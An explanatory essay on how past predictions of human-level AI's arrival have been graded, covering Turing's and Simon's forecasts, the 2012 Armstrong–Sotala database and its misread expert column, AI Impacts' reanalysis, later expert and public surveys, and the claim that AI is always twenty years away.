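# How past predictions of AI's arrival have been graded, and the Maes-Garreau law

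## What it takes to grade a prediction of when AI will arrive

Since 1950, computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have been predicting when human-level AI, meaning a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's, will arrive. Since about 2010, a much smaller group has collected those predictions, looked for patterns in them and graded the ones that came due. This work has produced the claims that experts predict AI's arrival no better than lay people do, that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away, and that predictors tend to place it just before their own deaths (a version of what the writer Kevin Kelly named the Maes-Garreau law). People have also long disagreed about how many of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions came true. Two of the oldest and most quoted predictions of AI show how much a grader has to decide before checking whether a prediction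 came true.

### Turing's and Simon's dates

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and has to say which is which. He believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

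Later writers shorten this. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the first large audit of such dates, gives it once as a 30% pass rate on the Turing test by 2000 and once simply as an AI passing the test by 2000. The second version is much harder to satisfy than what Turing wrote. Graders who use his own words still have to decide whether "about fifty years" ends in 2000 or could stretch to 2004. Turing measured storage as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, so his figure of 10⁹ is roughly 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of his day. If a program succeeded with far more memory than that, a grader would have to decide whether the figure was part of the prediction or only Turing's guess at what the job would need. He also wrote that such programming would be "possible", so the absence of a winning program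 in 2000 doesn't quite refute him. Measuring a 30% error rate also takes many sessions, because even with a hundred, chance alone can move the result by about nine percentage points either way.

The 70 per cent is also easy to misread. It describes how often the interrogator guesses right, not Turing's confidence in his prediction, which he didn't quantify.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, is usually graded more harshly. In a typical verdict, *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (RealClearBooks, 2020) says that Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", and that he was wrong "of course", though perhaps only about the timing. But Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces the sentence to Simon's *The New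 Science of Management Decision* (1960). The later date presumably comes from Simon's *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), since an online reading list, *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001*, treats the two titles as one work. So the prediction fell due in 1980 or 1985, depending on which book the grader uses.

The surrounding passage, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, matters more than the five years. Simon was forecasting which occupations people would have in twenty years. He wrote that machines would be technologically able to do any work, but that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the AI Impacts surveys' term for unaided machines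 that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

That reading is right about cost and less convincing about ability. Comparative advantage concerns who is *relatively* better at a task. The economist Richard Langlois gives the textbook example in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002). One person may be better than a colleague at both management and secretarial work, but it can still be more efficient to leave the secretarial work to the colleague. Simon could therefore expect people to keep their jobs and also believe that machines would be able to do them. Taken literally, his sentence is about technical ability, and it failed on either due date, because no machine of 1985 could clear the tables in a busy restaurant.

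A grader would reach a different verdict from another text that Simon wrote in the same year on largely the same subject. In this 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, he described the economy of 1985 in the same terms of comparative advantage, and Langlois finds that the essay's predictions hold up remarkably well.

Sometimes it isn't even clear that the predictor made the prediction. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it and later said that the journalist had made it up. Muehlhauser lists enough other errors in the article, such as calling Turing "Ronald", to take the denial seriously, but he grants that nobody can now be sure what Minsky expected in 1970. The prediction had failed by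 1978, but it's unclear whether it should count against Minsky.

### What makes a prediction scorable

A *timeline prediction* gives a date, a date range or a probability by a certain date for the arrival of some AI capability. Armstrong and Sotala use the term more narrowly, for predictions of when AI with human-comparable abilities will arrive. A prediction's *lead time* is the number of years between the day someone makes it and the date it names. *Resolution* means deciding, under a stated rule, whether the predicted event happened. A prediction is *scorable* if independent graders applying the same rule can mark it right or wrong once the date has passed.

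Simon's 1957 talk, which Muehlhauser also quotes, contains predictions that range from easy to impossible to grade. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion. Anyone could check that in 1967, and it was false. He also said that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, which a grader could mark only after deciding which critics and how many. Finally, he said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This is the most important of the three claims, but nobody can ever mark it wrong because it has no deadline. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, did give numbers in 1977, but his range of "five to 500 years" was too wide to grade.

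Graders can make some vague statements checkable by rewriting them. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, dated or not, and try to extract checkable claims from arguments that don't obviously contain them. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, for example, argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain self-referring sentence about itself. They extract from this the weaker claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. They warn that an unfriendly grader can exaggerate a claim until it fails, and a friendly one can weaken it until it is very unlikely to fail. The extracted claim is usually more likely to be true than the original because it rules out less, so the grade depends partly on how the claim was rewritten.

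Even a prediction that gives a number of years can be ambiguous. Armstrong and Sotala give the example of "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date. Simon's "within twenty years" has a lead time of twenty years if the grader treats it as a deadline, and ten if the grader takes the middle of the range.

People also change their predictions. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the date for machines that would take over the hardest scientific problems. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not arrive before the end of the century, and in 1970 he put it at 1994, give or take ten years. An auditor has to choose whether to count four failures or to grade only the last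 prediction, which ran until 2004, and credit Good for revising his date as the evidence came in.

### Grading, and testing for patterns

An audit of timeline predictions can grade them or test them for patterns. Grading compares a prediction with what happened, so it has to wait for the predicted date. A pattern test compares predictions with one another, or with facts about the people who made them, such as their age, so it can start at once. Of the 95 timeline predictions that Armstrong and Sotala worked with in 2012, 15 had already failed. The great majority had dates that were still in the future, but nearly all of them could be included in a chart of lead times.

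Pattern tests have this reach, but they don't measure accuracy directly. If people asked in 1960, 1980 and 2000 all predicted AI in twenty years, at most one of those groups can be right, and their answers seem to depend more on when they were asked than on the state of the machines. That is a reason to trust the next prediction of "twenty years" less, but it doesn't prove that prediction wrong.

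Grading introduces its own bias because it leaves out predictions whose dates haven't passed. Suppose that in 1980 ten people each predicted a different year for human-level AI, at ten-year intervals from 1990 to 2080. An auditor working in 2012 could grade only the first three, and all would be wrong, giving a hit rate (the share of graded predictions marked true) of zero. Those three have an average lead time of 20 years, compared with 55 for the whole group. If human-level AI then arrived in 2040, the person who named that year would have been right, but the 2012 audit would have left out her prediction.

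The zero was also guaranteed, because until someone builds a machine that graders accept as human-level, every prediction of its arrival that comes due counts as a failure, however good the reasons behind it. These failures show that those predictors were too early, but what they show about predictors in general depends on how many predictions are still pending. If three out of ten predictions have come due and failed, that is weak evidence of optimism, while nine out of ten would be strong evidence. So a hit rate for human-level AI means little unless the auditor also reports how many predictions have yet to come due.

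Sceptics' correct predictions, such as "no human-level AI before 2000", could in principle offset the optimists' failed ones, but sceptics seldom gave dates. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a panel in 1961, John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, responded to Minsky's optimistic bets by asking how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Both remarks look sensible in hindsight, but neither included a date that could be checked. Muehlhauser suspects that many early researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish that view. The resulting selection bias, a distortion caused by differences between the statements collected and those left out, makes the researchers of the 1960s look more uniformly hopeful than they may have been.

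### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives a probability can get a graded mark instead of a tick or a cross. The usual rule is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write *p* for the probability given and *o* for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then

(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 70% earns (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time, which makes a handy yardstick for knowing nothing.

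A single score is little evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose that, for events that happen 70% of the time, one forecaster always says 70% and a bolder one always says 95%. When an event happens, the bolder forecaster scores better, with 0.0025 against 0.09 (lower is better). When it doesn't, he scores worse, with about 0.90 against 0.49. Over many events he averages 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50%, while the forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21. Yet if the events are independent, the better forecaster has only a 30% chance of leading after one event and about an 85% chance after ten.

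The same rule is hard to apply to a bare date, such as "human-level AI in 2029". If the grader reads this as certainty that the machine will exist by the end of 2029, the score is either 0 or 1, and a forecaster who may only have meant "probably" gets the worst possible score if wrong. If the grader reads it as a median, meaning an even chance of arrival by then, the score is 0.25 whatever happens, so it depends only on the confidence the grader assumed. Counting the years of error avoids having to assume a confidence, but it only works once the machine exists.

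Collecting predictions from more people doesn't help much either. If ninety-five people predict when the same machine will arrive, they have made ninety-five forecasts of one event, and they will largely look good or bad together. A track record requires predictions of many separate events, which in practice means smaller milestones on the way to AI. Armstrong and Sotala recommend assessing these wherever a predictor has offered them, as Kurzweil did.

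### Why experts may do badly at this

There was reason to expect predictions of AI's arrival to be poor even before anyone analysed a database of them. Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological studies of expert judgement to tabulate the features of a task that go with good and bad performance. Experts tend to do well when the task repeats, when they can break it into parts and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. The arrival of human-level AI happens once and is hard to break into parts, and most people who predict its date won't learn for decades whether they were right. The only feature they count as clearly favourable is that everyone expects errors and allows for them.

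Armstrong and Sotala also separate progress that comes from "grind", a known amount of work and money, from progress that depends on an insight nobody has had yet. People estimate grind fairly well. Insights are harder to predict, and mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they know what the problem is. Someone who predicts that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed is treating the whole problem as grind. Armstrong and Sotala think anyone making such a prediction should argue that no new insight is needed, which people often fail to do.

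These points are about the task of forecasting, so they give a reason to doubt any given date but don't show that it is wrong. Experts can improve their position by building explicit models or by publishing interim predictions and checking them. The field has also had some feedback, though it came slowly. According to the histories Muehlhauser read, by the early to mid 1970s most AI researchers had seen how hard the problem was and had grown wary of optimistic dates. But a forecaster learns from a missed deadline only that AI will arrive later than he predicted, not how much later.

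## The 2012 database and the claim that experts and lay people predict alike

Armstrong and Sotala drew their 95 timeline predictions from a larger collection of 257. The Singularity Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature since 1950 for predictions about AI. Kaj Sotala, who worked for the institute, sorted the predictions by type and by the kind of argument behind them. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute converted the ones that mentioned a time into dates. They concluded, among other things, that experts' predictions look just like lay people's, but that conclusion turned out to depend on a misread column in the spreadsheet.

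### Turning statements into years

The collection defined predictions broadly. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, the blog post that first presented the data, counted even the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 of the 257 entries could be read as timelines for human-level AI, and very few of those gave a year by which it had a 50% chance of arriving. Some gave ranges, summarised surveys, or were about childlike or superintelligent machines.

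Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single "median" year, using rules he set out in a second post, *AI timeline prediction data*. For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If a predictor gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he used that year, and for a survey he used the median expert's answer. If a predictor gave a date only for AI below or above human level, Armstrong used it unchanged, reasoning that such predictions were few and split roughly evenly between the two.

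The rule is easy to apply to "between 2020 and 2040", which becomes 2030. But "within thirty years", written in 2000, becomes 2015 if it means a range and 2030 if it means an end date. "During this century", written in 2005, becomes 2052 as a range and 2100 as an end date. Armstrong read extracts from the papers to decide which meaning fitted. The database records a statement such as "superintelligence by 2045" as 2045, although anyone who expects a superintelligent machine by then presumably expects a human-level one no later, and perhaps much sooner.

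Surveys lost the most information, because a poll of a hundred researchers became one entry with the same weight as one journalist's guess. A reader of the first post pointed this out and suggested splitting surveys into individual answers where the originals allowed it.

Armstrong was open about how much of this was judgement. He published the data with and without his own median years and invited others to produce their own, asking them to fix their criteria in advance. The list also includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He classed it as non-expert, and by 2012 he no longer stood by it.

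### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala reported 62 predictions by experts, meaning people with expertise in fields such as AI research or software development, and 33 by non-experts such as journalists and other writers. Charts of the two groups' lead times looked almost identical. The most common range among experts was 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of their predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-experts' (39%). In a 2014 paper on the same data, Armstrong and colleagues reported that the predicted years, excluding those after 2100, had a standard deviation of 26 years among experts and 27 among non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala suggested that the similar lead times hint at similar psychological processes in both groups. They even said there seems to be no such thing as an AI expert when it comes to timelines.

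The result would have been weak even with correct labels. They compared the charts by eye, and Armstrong explained in the comments on the first post that he had skipped a formal test because, with so little data, it would only give "a spurious feeling of certainty". By a rough calculation, shares of 34% and 39% in groups of 62 and 33 are compatible with a true gap anywhere from 15 percentage points in one direction to 26 in the other. The post also mentioned that amateurs were relatively more likely to put AI more than 75 years away, a difference that later accounts omitted.

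Similar dates also wouldn't show that experts know no more than lay people, because lay people may get their dates from experts. In a 2012 online discussion of the paper *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, one participant recalled that many of the non-experts in the database had done this. Another had the impression that predictors rarely referred to one another.

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, found the error while going through the spreadsheet for other purposes. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) reported that the public data do not divide people into experts and non-experts. Eight columns instead record how each predictor arrived at a date, with headings such as "outside view", "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" column marks 62 predictions and leaves 33 unmarked, which matches the sizes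 of the two groups in the 2012 paper. Sotala told her that this column must have been mistaken for a division between experts and non-experts, and he and Armstrong both accepted that the finding rested on a mistake.

"Expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and gave no further reasons, and non-experts who relied on the judgement of experts. The 33 predictions in the other group were therefore a mixture of predictions by lay people and predictions by experts who had offered a model or an argument. Five people appear in both groups, because they gave reasons on one occasion and not on another: Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Grace remarks that it is less surprising that experts and non-experts predict alike "when they are literally the same people". The "non-experts" also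 included Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both work on AI professionally. The "experts" included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article that quoted Minsky.

The repeated names account for only a little over 10% of the data, and Grace, who hadn't checked every entry, saw about ten that were obviously in the wrong place. Suppose that experts and lay people really differed by 20 years on average. With ten wrong labels, five on each side, the two columns would still differ by about 15 years, which might well be visible on a chart. With forty wrong labels, twenty on each side, the difference would shrink to less than two years. So the mix-up removes the support for the claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. Armstrong and Sotala had accidentally found something else, that predictions with stated reasons look much like predictions without them. Grace doubts that this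 means much, since Kurzweil gives the same date whether or not he mentions trends in computer hardware.

The correction has not spread as far as the claim. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* listed the finding as "in doubt" in June 2015, almost a year before Grace published the details. But three documents still present the claim without a warning. The abstract of the 2012 paper, in the copy that Open Philanthropy hosts, describes expert predictions as indistinguishable from non-expert ones. The introduction of the 2014 article, in the copy from Oxford, reports no visible difference between the two. The summary of Armstrong's original post also includes the claim, and the update at the top of the post is about a different finding.

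### A second reading of the data

AI Impacts had meanwhile made a cleaner version of the spreadsheet, with 65 entries instead of 95, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists the changes. AI Impacts removed the entries that stood for whole surveys, because it considered a survey median too different from one person's public statement. It also removed duplicates from different sources and repeat predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. Under that rule, at most two of I. J. Good's guesses of 1959, 1962, 1965 and 1970 could stay. AI Impacts also dropped some data that seemed to come from a biased collection and some entries that weren't about general AI, and it added a few predictions that the original search had missed.

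It then reread every statement and recorded up to two years instead of Armstrong's one. The *minimum probable year*, or minPY, is the earliest year in which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist. The *maximum improbable year*, or maxIY, is the latest year in which the statement implies that human-level AI is less likely than not to exist. Many statements give only one of these years. The table applies both systems to four invented statements, all dated 2010.

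| Statement | Armstrong's "median" year | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will arrive in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| "Within thirty years" | 2025 as a range, 2040 as an end date | 2040 | none |
| "During this century" | 2055 as a range, 2100 as an end date | 2100 | none |
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | no arrival date to take | none | 2080 |

AI Impacts saw faults in both systems. Under Armstrong's rule, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can be dated fifty years apart, though the speakers probably mean much the same thing. Under the new rule, someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minPY of 3000, even though they may well think AI likely by 2100. A minPY is therefore an upper limit on the year by which the predictor would give AI even odds.

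The choice of reading makes little difference to the median prediction. Under Armstrong's reading the median was 2030, before and after the cleaning. The median minPY is 2037 and the median maxIY is 2033. The mean changes much more, from 2040 in the original data to 2067 under the new reading, but a few very distant dates are enough to cause that.

AI Impacts also added a classification of the predictors to the cleaned data. It sorted them into four groups: researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the subfield that tries to build machines with general rather than specialised abilities; other AI researchers; futurists; and everyone else. The next table gives the median minPY for statements since 2000. Its last two columns come from a recount that Armstrong supplied for Grace's 2016 post, using the same four groups but statements from all periods.

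| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median minPY since 2000 | Lead time of 10–25 years, all periods | Lead time over 75 years, all periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

These groups' predictions don't look alike. The medians for AGI researchers and other AI researchers are 18 years apart, and the full spread is about seventy years. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the futurists' median as 2031. It also compares AGI researchers with other AI researchers at the same rank of optimism within their groups. The most optimistic members of the two groups differ by about five years, and the least optimistic by at least sixty.

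The samples are tiny, though. Armstrong's percentages for "others" fit a group of eight people, in which case the 13% is one person. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, says that a colleague sorted people into the groups quickly, using his knowledge of the field and some online searching. He didn't think he had looked at the predicted dates first, but he probably knew some of them already. Grace suspects that he may have been more willing to call someone a futurist if that person sounded confident about futuristic technology. If so, the futurists' early dates and the "others'" late dates partly result from the sorting. This problem affects the division between AGI researchers and other AI researchers less, and both of those groups are at least twice as large as the other two.

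AI Impacts didn't check whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier than their colleagues. The statements since 2000 cover at least twelve years, so two people who both said "in thirty years", one in 2001 and the other in 2011, would give dates ten years apart despite agreeing on how long AI will take. Timing has an even larger effect on the statements from before 2000, where the median prediction is 1988 for AI researchers and 2031 for futurists. Much of that gap exists because AI researchers made their predictions very early in the field's history.

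### Why AGI researchers name earlier dates

Grace considers three explanations for the gap between AGI researchers and the rest of the field. The first is the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, which would make AGI researchers' dates too early. The second is expertise, since people close to the work may see before others do that AI is coming soon. The third is selection bias, since researchers who think human-level AI is near have more reason to go into AGI than those who think it is centuries off.

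Selection can produce a gap even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose that many equally well-informed people make honest estimates of when AI will arrive, using the same evidence. Their guesses scatter evenly around 2050, and about two-thirds fall within twenty years of it. If only those who guess a date before 2050 enter the field, a survey of the field will give a median of about 2037, which is 13 years earlier than the median for the whole group.

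AGI researchers' predictions deserve more weight than everyone else's if the explanation is expertise, but less weight, or at least a correction, if it is the planning fallacy or selection. Grace asked whether the shape of the data could show which explanation is right. The planning fallacy might shrink every lead time by the same fraction, turning forty years into twenty, for example. Selection would make the AGI researchers look like the more optimistic part of the AI researchers. Expertise might produce a narrower range of dates, or gaps at dates that no expert predicts. With 13 predictions in one group and 16 in the other, all three explanations would produce similar curves, and all roughly fit the data.

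More predictions of the same kind wouldn't help much in choosing between the explanations, because they differ over things the spreadsheet doesn't record. To measure selection, someone would have to ask people for their predicted dates before they chose a field and again afterwards. Measuring expertise would require checking whether AGI researchers did better than others at predicting events that have since happened. Grace finds it hard to imagine that selection plays no part, which seems right, but the size of its effect is unknown.

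AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* tries to estimate an upper limit for the selection bias. Most of the plausible reasons for the groups to differ would lead AGI researchers to predict earlier dates than other people, so the bias should be no larger than the observed gaps. These are about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and outsiders. The argument allows that expertise could make predictions earlier or later, but assumes that it doesn't offset much of the bias. If knowing the field leads people to predict later dates, it could offset part of the selection bias, and the observed gap would then understate that bias.

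Optimists joining a field don't bias a forecast if the forecaster samples everyone evenly, but some groups make more predictions and are surveyed more often than others. AGI and other AI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000, and 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers. Any overall median therefore depends mostly on the mix of groups. Grace estimates that changing the proportions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers among the "experts" could move the experts' median by around two decades.

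### Volunteered statements and survey answers

There is also a second kind of selection within each group, because the database consists of statements that people chose to publish. As a reader of Armstrong's first post observed, someone who expects AI soon has more reason to talk about it in public than someone who expects it in two hundred years. Survey respondents are asked for their predictions, so their answers should be more representative if the survey reaches a fair sample.

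AI Impacts compared seven surveys with statements volunteered by similar people. AI researchers interviewed by the writer Alexander Kruel gave a median date of 2062, eleven years later than AI researchers in the database. Participants in a 2009 AGI conference gave dates seven years later than AGI researchers in the database, while the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed gave dates two years earlier. Dates in a survey by the sociologist William Bainbridge were 23 years later than those in the statements of "others". The remaining three surveys fell within the expected range. AI Impacts concludes that surveys give dates on the order of a decade later than volunteered statements do.

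That figure is shaky. Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of the comparison, so two of the seven rows partly compare the data with themselves. The 23-year gap depends on a median of 2062 for "others", but AI Impacts' own median for that group since 2000 is 2101. Using 2101 would put Bainbridge's respondents 16 years earlier than the volunteers instead of 23 years later. On the other hand, the true gap may be wider than the table suggests, because a survey usually asks for the year at which AI becomes more likely than not, and a minPY can be later than that. AI Impacts calls the results a ballpark estimate, and they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

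A clearer example is a survey published in 1973 by Donald Michie, a British AI researcher. He asked experts when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, and the most common answer was "more than 50 years". MIRI considers his sample more representative than those of other surveys and judges that these experts did pretty well. Yet Armstrong found no prediction in the database from before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away. He attributed this to sceptics of the time tending to call AI impossible instead of giving a date. Michie's sceptical respondents did give an answer, but the database doesn't show it because it collects published dates and reduces each survey to a single one. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues cite the survey as a single data point suggesting that experts who publish predictions differ from the mainstream of their fields.

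### Asking experts and the public the same question

None of this settles whether experts and lay people predict alike. A fair test would sort people by what they do and ask them all the same question at the same time. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, did this in January and February 2017 for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). He surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a news site that publishes articles by academics. He defined high-level machine intelligence more loosely than the AI Impacts surveys do, as a computer that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would exist.

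| Median answer | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The dates by which experts and lay readers gave machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving were 22 years apart, and their dates for a 90% chance were about half a century apart. The two expert groups nearly agreed with each other. The same people also marked which of 70 occupations they thought were at risk of automation within two decades. Those who expected machine intelligence later marked fewer occupations, so the dates weren't idle guesses.

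His lay sample did not represent the general public. The readers were young and highly educated, and they found the questionnaire through an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players, which also discussed how many jobs machines could take. Some of the gap may come from that article. But *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a survey of 2,000 Americans by the research group GovAI, found the public even more hopeful in 2018. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that within ten years machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. When GovAI combined the answers with the method Grace and co-authors had used for AI researchers, the public's forecast reached 50% in 2026 and the researchers' in 2061.

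The researchers had answered a harder question, about machines that outdo all humans at all tasks. GovAI doubts that this explains the 35-year gap, partly because an earlier pilot with a different definition also produced early dates. GovAI also looked separately at the 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering. Their median estimate was a 50% chance within ten years, against 54% for everyone else, and a 73% chance within fifty years, against 88%. They were somewhat more cautious than the other respondents, but still much closer to the general public than to the researchers.

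These surveys contradict the 2012 claim and are hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' account of selection. If optimists go into AI, outsiders should expect AI to arrive later than AI researchers do, as the six "others" in the database did. But Walsh and GovAI found that outsiders expected it decades earlier. Perhaps working on AI teaches people how hard it is, and this outweighs the optimism that drew them in. The "others" in the database were also unusual outsiders, because they had thought about AI enough to publish a date for it. The surveys are not evidence against selection *within* the field, between AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

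Walsh raises that kind of selection when discussing a well-known poll from 2012 and 2013 by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Its 170 respondents gave a median date of 2040 for even odds, almost the same as Walsh's lay readers. The largest group, 72 people, came from an AGI conference, where 64% of the delegates answered, compared with 31% of everyone the poll approached. Only 29 came from a list of the most cited authors in AI. The AGI delegates typically gave earlier dates than the rest. Experts can therefore appear to agree with the public or to predict dates more than twenty years later, depending on which experts a poll reaches.

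More recent panels have tried to control who answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel puts the same questions to computer scientists, economists, people in industry, policy experts, about 1,400 members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the experts expected much faster progress in AI than the public did.

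Walsh and GovAI found the reverse. The panel's first three rounds asked mostly about near-term progress and adoption, so the results don't show that the public now expects human-level AI later than experts do. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that lay people are always more hopeful than experts. Experts also saw language models improve very quickly between 2017 and 2025, and may have revised their predictions more than the public did.

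The wording of the questions can mislead here too. For one question about the state of AI in 2030, panellists estimated what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the closest match. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these estimates as if they were probabilities of the scenarios themselves, but expecting 23% of the panel to pick a scenario is different from giving it a 23% chance of happening. The institute changed the wording after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

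In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* puts the median expert's date at 2050 and the median superforecaster's at 2047. Both dates assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the experts' median probability for that was 80%. Someone who gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, and 2050 as the halfway point if it comes, is giving only about a 40% chance by 2050. The 2050 date therefore makes the experts look more optimistic than they are, and it isn't directly comparable with Walsh's 2061.

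The three-year gap between specialists and skilled non-specialists is much smaller than the gaps between groups in the older data. It isn't evidence that lay people predict like experts, because the institute's superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy. Superforecasters have also disagreed more with people who follow AI in the past. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that in 2022 a group of 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. That was much later than the forecast for the same definition on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus draws people who are unusually interested in AI, and adds that the superforecasters answered before the release of ChatGPT, which led many people to bring their dates forward.

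## The claim that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away

An old complaint about AI forecasting is that human-level AI is always about twenty years away, no matter who makes the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala called this a folk theorem and tested it on the 2012 database. The *twenty-year pattern* is the claim that predictions of human-level AI cluster at lead times of 15 to 25 years, whenever people make them. For it to hold, predictions must fall in that band more often than one would otherwise expect, and must keep doing so for decades. There is mixed evidence that predictions cluster this way and poor evidence that the clustering persisted.

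### The 2012 count

In the 2012 database, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years away. The misread column doesn't affect this count, which is the same however the predictors are labeled. Armstrong and Sotala call their chart for experts only "weak evidence" that experts prefer this range.

A common explanation is that someone who predicts AI in about twenty years gets credit for working on something that will soon matter, while nobody can prove the prediction wrong during their career. But twenty years gives little protection. Herbert Simon was about 44 when he published his twenty-year prediction in 1960, and he lived for sixteen years after the later of its two possible due dates. The explanation works better for people already close to retirement.

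Most of the 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 were made before the "AI winter", a slump in the field that Armstrong and Sotala place in the eighties and nineties. They charted the failed predictions separately by how many years away they had put AI, and saw an "uncanny similarity" to their charts for experts and non-experts. They concluded that recent predictions may well suffer from the same biases and errors.

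This comparison is weaker than it looks. The 15 failures are also among the 95 predictions in the other two charts, so some of the similarity comes from comparing a group with itself. Two people can also give the same lead time without making the same mistake. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1965 was wrong because nobody had built a human-level machine by 1985, but that is little evidence about whether someone who said "twenty years" in 2010 will be wrong in 2030.

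### How many predictions would fall in the band anyway

Whether 36% is a lot depends on what share one would expect if people had no special preference for twenty years. If they picked each of the next hundred years equally often, a ten-year band would hold 10% of the predictions. But people care much more about the difference between 5 and 10 years than about the difference between 75 and 80, so one wouldn't expect them to spread their predictions evenly.

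For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked panels of experts to date dozens of future inventions. The experts' disagreement grew roughly in proportion to how far off they expected an invention to be. If the median answer was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers typically ran from about two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*. A logarithmic scale suits such data because equal ratios take up equal space on it, so the step from 10 to 20 years is as long as the step from 40 to 80.

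So a simple baseline is to spread lead times evenly on a logarithmic scale from 5 to 100 years. The share that falls between *a* and *b* years is then

ln(*b*/*a*) / ln(100/5)

which gives 17% for the band from 15 to 25 years and 31% for the wider band from 10 to 25. By this standard the 2012 count is high. The baseline would put about 16 of the 95 predictions in the narrower band, and the database has 34.

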